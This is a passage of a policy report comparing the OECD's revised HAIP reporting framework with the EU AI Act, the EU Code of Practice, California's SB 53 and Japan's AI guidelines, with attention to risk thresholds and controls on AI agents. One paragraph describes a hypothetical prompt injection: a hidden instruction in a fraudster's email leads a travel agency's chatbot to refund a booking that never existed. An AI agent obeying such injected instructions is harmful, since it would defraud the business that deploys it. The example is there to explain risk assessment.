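The OECD now asks organisations for links to whatever they have ticked. Under version 1, a company could report that it published its policy without showing where, so the links make that claim much easier to check. Readers still have to open the document to see whether it is a frontier safety framework or a statement of company values. Another box in the same list mentions "indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks", but it also covers a system's abilities, limitations and suitable uses, so a tick there doesn't show that the organisation has published any thresholds.

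Version 1 included a good question about when and under what circumstances an organisation updates its policies. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 version, in 21.A, is about how often it updates them, and the examples include major incidents and changes in regulation. A developer that had just loosened its thresholds could answer "every year" without mentioning the change.

### Questions about agents

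AI agents, which version 1 did not mention, come up in nine of the 31 questions in version 2.0, making them the largest new subject on the form. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with some independence, using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

Organisations that develop or deploy agents tick the controls they use:

- limits on what an agent can do, such as a list of permitted tools
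- human approval for sensitive actions, or a way to interrupt the agent
- monitoring for unusual behaviour
- logs of the agent's actions

Organisations can also tick a box for "Not currently implemented", so they can easily report that they have no controls. Elsewhere, they report whether they can interrupt a series of actions or revoke an agent's authority, how they assess risks from agents that interact with each other, and whether they tell users when an agent is buying something or sending a message for them. The ability to interrupt an agent is the closest thing to a stopping rule in version 2.0, but it applies only to systems already running and doesn't halt the development of a dangerous one.

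### Who pledged and who reported

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete the new form, about fifteen of which had reported in the first round. French organisations are prominent on the list, including the consultancy Capgemini, the Paris transport operator RATP and several start-ups. No French organisation had reported in 2025, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, so some of the new interest probably came from French efforts to recruit participants.

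The list of pledges was a poor guide to which companies would report. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere were on it, but Anthropic and Google were not. The OECD's register of reports shows that Anthropic and Google had both filed a second report by 30 November, while Amazon had not.

The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, more than in all of 2025. Only 16 of the first-round organisations had reported again by the end of November, so at least 15 of the 31 reports must have come from newcomers. This is good evidence that the framework now reaches more organisations, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the simpler form and how much to the publicity around the launch. At least twenty of the organisations that had pledged did not report in those months, but they can still report in time for the OECD's next analysis.

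### What the first 31 reports show about agents

Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, which Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi published on 1 December 2026. Some have a handful of research agents for internal use, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases. The uses include customer service, legal research and healthcare.

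Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they account for agents when managing risk across the lifecycle. Only eight described assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data, memory, connected systems and tasks. One of the eight, which has fewer than ten employees, checks each AI tool for what it could reach and "what it could do without human action".

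The whole system matters because a harmless model can do damage once it has tools. Suppose a travel agency connects a harmless chatbot to its inbox and payment account. A fraudster sends an email containing a hidden instruction for the chatbot to refund a booking that never existed. Testing the model in conversation might never reveal the problem, but someone who listed what the chatbot could read and what payments it could make would probably spot it.

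These counts show that most of the organisations that reported have thought about agents, but far fewer wrote about assessing them as whole systems. The counts don't measure how well any of the practices work, because an organisation can tick the box for agent risks whether it runs thorough tests every week or has held a single meeting.

The count of 20 may also be too high and the count of eight too low. Ticking a box is easy, so the 20 could include some organisations that do very little. Assessing the whole system has no box of its own, and Russo and Choi counted only the organisations that described it, which would leave out a company that does this routinely but didn't write about it. The true gap between the two practices could therefore be smaller than it looks.

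The counts also cannot be applied to companies in general, because the 31 organisations volunteered, and those with something to show had more reason to do so. With only 26 in the group, a single organisation changes a percentage by almost four points, and a frontier developer counts the same as a micro-enterprise. "Agent" is also a broad term on the form, covering systems that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools", so a chatbot that looks up train times may count alongside a system that writes software for days without supervision.

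### The whole supply chain, or away from the frontier?

The OECD's press release presents the redesign as an extension "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers" (OECD, May 2026). Salesforce, which contributed to version 2.0, welcomed the wider scope. Its chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, argued in a July article for the OECD that each new layer between the model and the user can create gaps in accountability. Salesforce benefits if businesses trust the AI agents it sells them, but the argument is sound. The company that trained the travel agency's model could not have known about the payment account, so only the agency, or whoever built the tool, could have limited the refunds.

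A critic could reply that the G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems, and that the OECD has turned its attention elsewhere. Most of the help in version 2.0 is for small firms. In the same press release, Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said that sharing these practices would contribute to "the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". That is a reasonable aim for an economic organisation, but it differs from preventing a model from helping someone make a weapon. If a developer trains such a model and lets thieves copy its weights, careful deployment by other firms cannot make up for that.

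Version 2.0 has a question about thresholds. Version 1, which the OECD still described as a form for developers of advanced systems, had none. The questions therefore don't support the claim of a retreat. Four of the five frontier developers from the first round have also reported again.

The critic has a stronger case on how the OECD used the three roles. A question meant for both a school and OpenAI has to let organisations without thresholds opt out, which means OpenAI's competitors can opt out too. But model developers now identify themselves on the first page, and the OECD used that answer for only one question, on training data. It could also have asked them a few extra questions, such as whether a model had crossed a threshold in the past year and what the company did next.

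## Have later laws and codes drawn on the Hiroshima texts?

Later rules have drawn on the Code mainly for its list of risks. Japan's guidelines for business cite the Code by name, and the EU's AI Act repeats most of the list without naming the source. The thresholds in European and Californian rules, and the duty to decide whether a model is safe enough to go ahead with, seem to come from frameworks that companies had already published rather than from the Code.

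### The list of risks in the EU's AI Act

EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after the G7 issued the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Neither Article 55 nor the paragraph in the Act's preamble that explains systemic risk mentions the Hiroshima process. That paragraph, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, attributes a list of dangers to unnamed "international approaches", and most of those dangers also appear in the Code.

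Whoever drafted the recital must have worked from the G7's version and not only from the earlier White House one. The recital includes several of the G7's additions: nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. It also repeats two apparent slips in the G7 text, "design acquisition" (missing a comma) and "an entire domain activity" (missing an "of").

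The recital's list opens with a danger that is not in the Code, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording matches the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at Britain's AI Safety Summit two days after the Code. The "international approaches" therefore include at least two documents. The recital also leaves out some of the Code's wording, such as the qualification that hacking abilities can be useful for defence.

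This is clear evidence of borrowing, but the EU took part in the G7 talks, so its officials may have written some of the words that the EU later reused.

A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties by itself. This one gained some practical weight in 2025, when the EU's Code of Practice cited it as part of the legal basis for identifying risks.

### Thresholds in the EU's Code of Practice

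The EU's Code of Practice is separate from the Hiroshima Code, despite the similar name. It gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds it. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

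Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a signatory has to do. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company writes a framework with measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier has to be higher than the model has reached.
2. It describes the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
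3. It runs lighter tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as an amount of computing power, and a full assessment before release.
4. It compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
5. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
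6. It sends the AI Office, the EU's supervisory body, a report with the test results and a detailed justification for going ahead.

Marram, the invented company with the dangerous biology model, would have faced stricter requirements as a signatory to the Code of Practice. Under the Hiroshima Code, it could decide what the model's performance meant after seeing it outperform the company's biologists. The Code of Practice would have required it to define a risk tier for biological weapons before seeing that result, perhaps based on how many of twenty students complete a difficult procedure with the model's help. The Code of Practice's rule on whether to proceed covers use as well as release, so it would seem to apply to giving the model to 400 employees.

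The Code of Practice also uses "appropriate" often, but its glossary defines the word. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something better. Applying the definition still takes judgement, but a regulator can ask a company to justify its choice against what the best developers do. The Hiroshima Code does not define the word, and no regulator can ask companies for such a justification under it.

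Companies still decide how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they must decide this in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance to suit a launch. A company could set its risk tiers too high, but it would have to defend them to the AI Office.

### Where the European thresholds came from

None of the ten commitments in the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter mentions the Hiroshima process. The chapter includes tiers, planned safeguards and a decision on whether to proceed. Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code has none of these, so the Code of Practice cannot have taken them from there. All three appear in the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024.

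The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the required framework as a new name for companies' existing ones and describes the model reports as "basically system cards". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily.

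None of this proves that the authors copied any particular company's policy. The AI Act calls for codes of practice to take account of international approaches, so the authors may well have consulted the Hiroshima Code. But unlike the companies' frameworks, it contained nothing they could use on thresholds.

The European rules go further than the companies' own frameworks in some respects, such as requiring measurable thresholds. The Future of Life Institute compared this requirement with company policies from 2025 and judged the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be mostly qualitative. xAI had set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but had not tied them to particular threats or safeguards. The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

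The Code of Practice also requires signatories to always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months before the Code's final text came out.

The European code was largely based on company frameworks, and it now influences them in turn. METR (2025) published a model safety framework for developers to adapt, drawing primarily on the EU chapter and secondarily on its own survey of company policies.

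### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Hiroshima Code has no such thresholds, so it is easier to tell which companies the Californian law covers. However, a computing threshold can miss a capable model trained efficiently.

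These companies have to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework has to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights. It also has to cover the risks of models used only by the company's own staff. The Hiroshima Code does not include this stage of internal use.

SB 53 does not cite the G7 or the Hiroshima process. Its legislative findings suggest that it drew on company practice instead, since they describe publishing frontier AI frameworks as something major developers already did voluntarily. Legislators objected that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The law also shares its vocabulary of thresholds, mitigations and catastrophic risk with the companies' policies.

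The law resembles Action 5 in requiring a published policy, clear governance and regular updates, but almost any corporate risk policy has these features, so the resemblance is too general to show influence. The law also requires companies to explain how they incorporate "international standards". A company could mention the Code in that explanation, although the Code is guidance and not a technical standard.

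SB 53 requires companies to follow their own written frameworks, so a company that ignores a stopping rule in its framework could be breaking the law. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 has no general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who scored the companies' frameworks, note that fines can reach $1 million per violation but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

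This gives companies a reason to promise less, much as the OECD's rules give them a reason to write vague HAIP reports. California limits the problem by requiring every framework to cover a list of subjects. A company that makes a material change must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul signatories had also agreed to publish their reasons for changes, but nobody could fine them if they didn't.

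### Japan, the G7 and the Paris Call

Japan, which held the G7 presidency when the Code came out, has used the text most openly. Two of its ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines name the Hiroshima texts, include the guiding principles in a section on advanced AI systems, and direct developers of those systems to the Code.

By adopting material directly from the Code, Japan's official guidelines also carry over its gaps. The guidelines are voluntary, and the material from the Code includes no thresholds or stopping rule. They therefore identify biological weapons and self-replicating models as risks, but don't specify the level of capability at which developers should act.

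The guidelines also divide businesses into developers, providers and users of AI. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework has three similar roles, but this is a common way to divide a supply chain, so the similarity is weak evidence that the OECD followed Japan.

Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. It does not name the Code, but it requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, and these could easily draw on the Hiroshima texts. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no fines for those that don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer advice. A Japanese developer that ignored the Code would face criticism and perhaps official attention, whereas a Californian developer could be fined for ignoring its own framework.

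In 2026, the G7's own approach to disclosure still depended on the reporting framework, which the OECD continues to describe as voluntary. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Its promise on outside testing is, if anything, looser than Action 1 of the Code, which calls for independent external testing without that condition.

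### Can one HAIP report serve several regimes?

In its launch statement, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2025), the OECD said it hoped the reporting framework would promote "interoperability and consistency" between systems of AI governance. Salesforce makes a stronger claim in *HAIP transforming transparency from AI compliance burden to competitive advantage*. It argues that without interoperability, a company has to translate its commitments again for every regulatory context, and that the HAIP framework provides the "infrastructure" to avoid this.

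The best evidence for the claim is CeSIA's finding that most of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that EU rules cover. Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter presented the results in an article for the OECD and conclude that a company can draw on evidence prepared for the EU for its HAIP report. The article gives their own views, not the OECD's.

But CeSIA counted questions on the OECD's form, so its results suggest how much of a HAIP report a company could fill in from its European paperwork. They don't show how much of that paperwork a HAIP report could replace, which could be much less.

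Inside Privacy's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* describes the similarities with EU and American state rules as thematic, and traces them to the OECD AI Principles. That is too weak for the AI Act's list of risks, which repeats whole phrases from the Code, but it fits the questionnaire well. The rules and the form cover many of the same subjects while requiring different things:

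| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | HAIP report, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, set in advance | A published account of thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | A description of thresholds, or of policies or processes used instead |
| Going ahead | Only if the risks are acceptable | According to the company's own framework | No question about when development would stop |
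| Reports on models | To the AI Office, by the time of release | Published, by the time of release | One report a year, which need not cover particular models |
| Serious incidents | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A description of how the organisation handles incidents |
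| If the company fails | The Commission can impose fines under the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | The OECD may remove its name and logo |

A frontier developer that filed only a HAIP report would therefore fail to meet most of its specific duties in Europe and California, if only because of the timing. If a model contributed to a serious disruption of a power grid, a signatory to the Code of Practice would normally have two days from learning of the model's involvement to make an initial report. A HAIP report due the following spring would come too late to help restore power.

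A developer could not meet the EU's reporting requirements just by attaching its HAIP report. The model report for the AI Office has to include all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an account of the model's safeguards and their limits. If the company didn't use independent evaluators, it has to explain why it was allowed not to. Organisations use the HAIP form to describe which practices they follow, so even full and honest answers would contain little of this information.

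The OECD publishes HAIP reports in full. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office sees a company's full framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public could therefore learn something about a company's practice from its HAIP report that the company leaves out of what it publishes under the Code. A HAIP report may also save a small firm with no frontier duties from writing a different account for every customer who asks how it manages AI.

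California's law could make some HAIP reports more reliable. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban seems to extend beyond the documents that the law itself requires. If the law covered Marram and the company exaggerated its outside testing for weapons risks in a HAIP report, California's attorney general might be able to sue the company.
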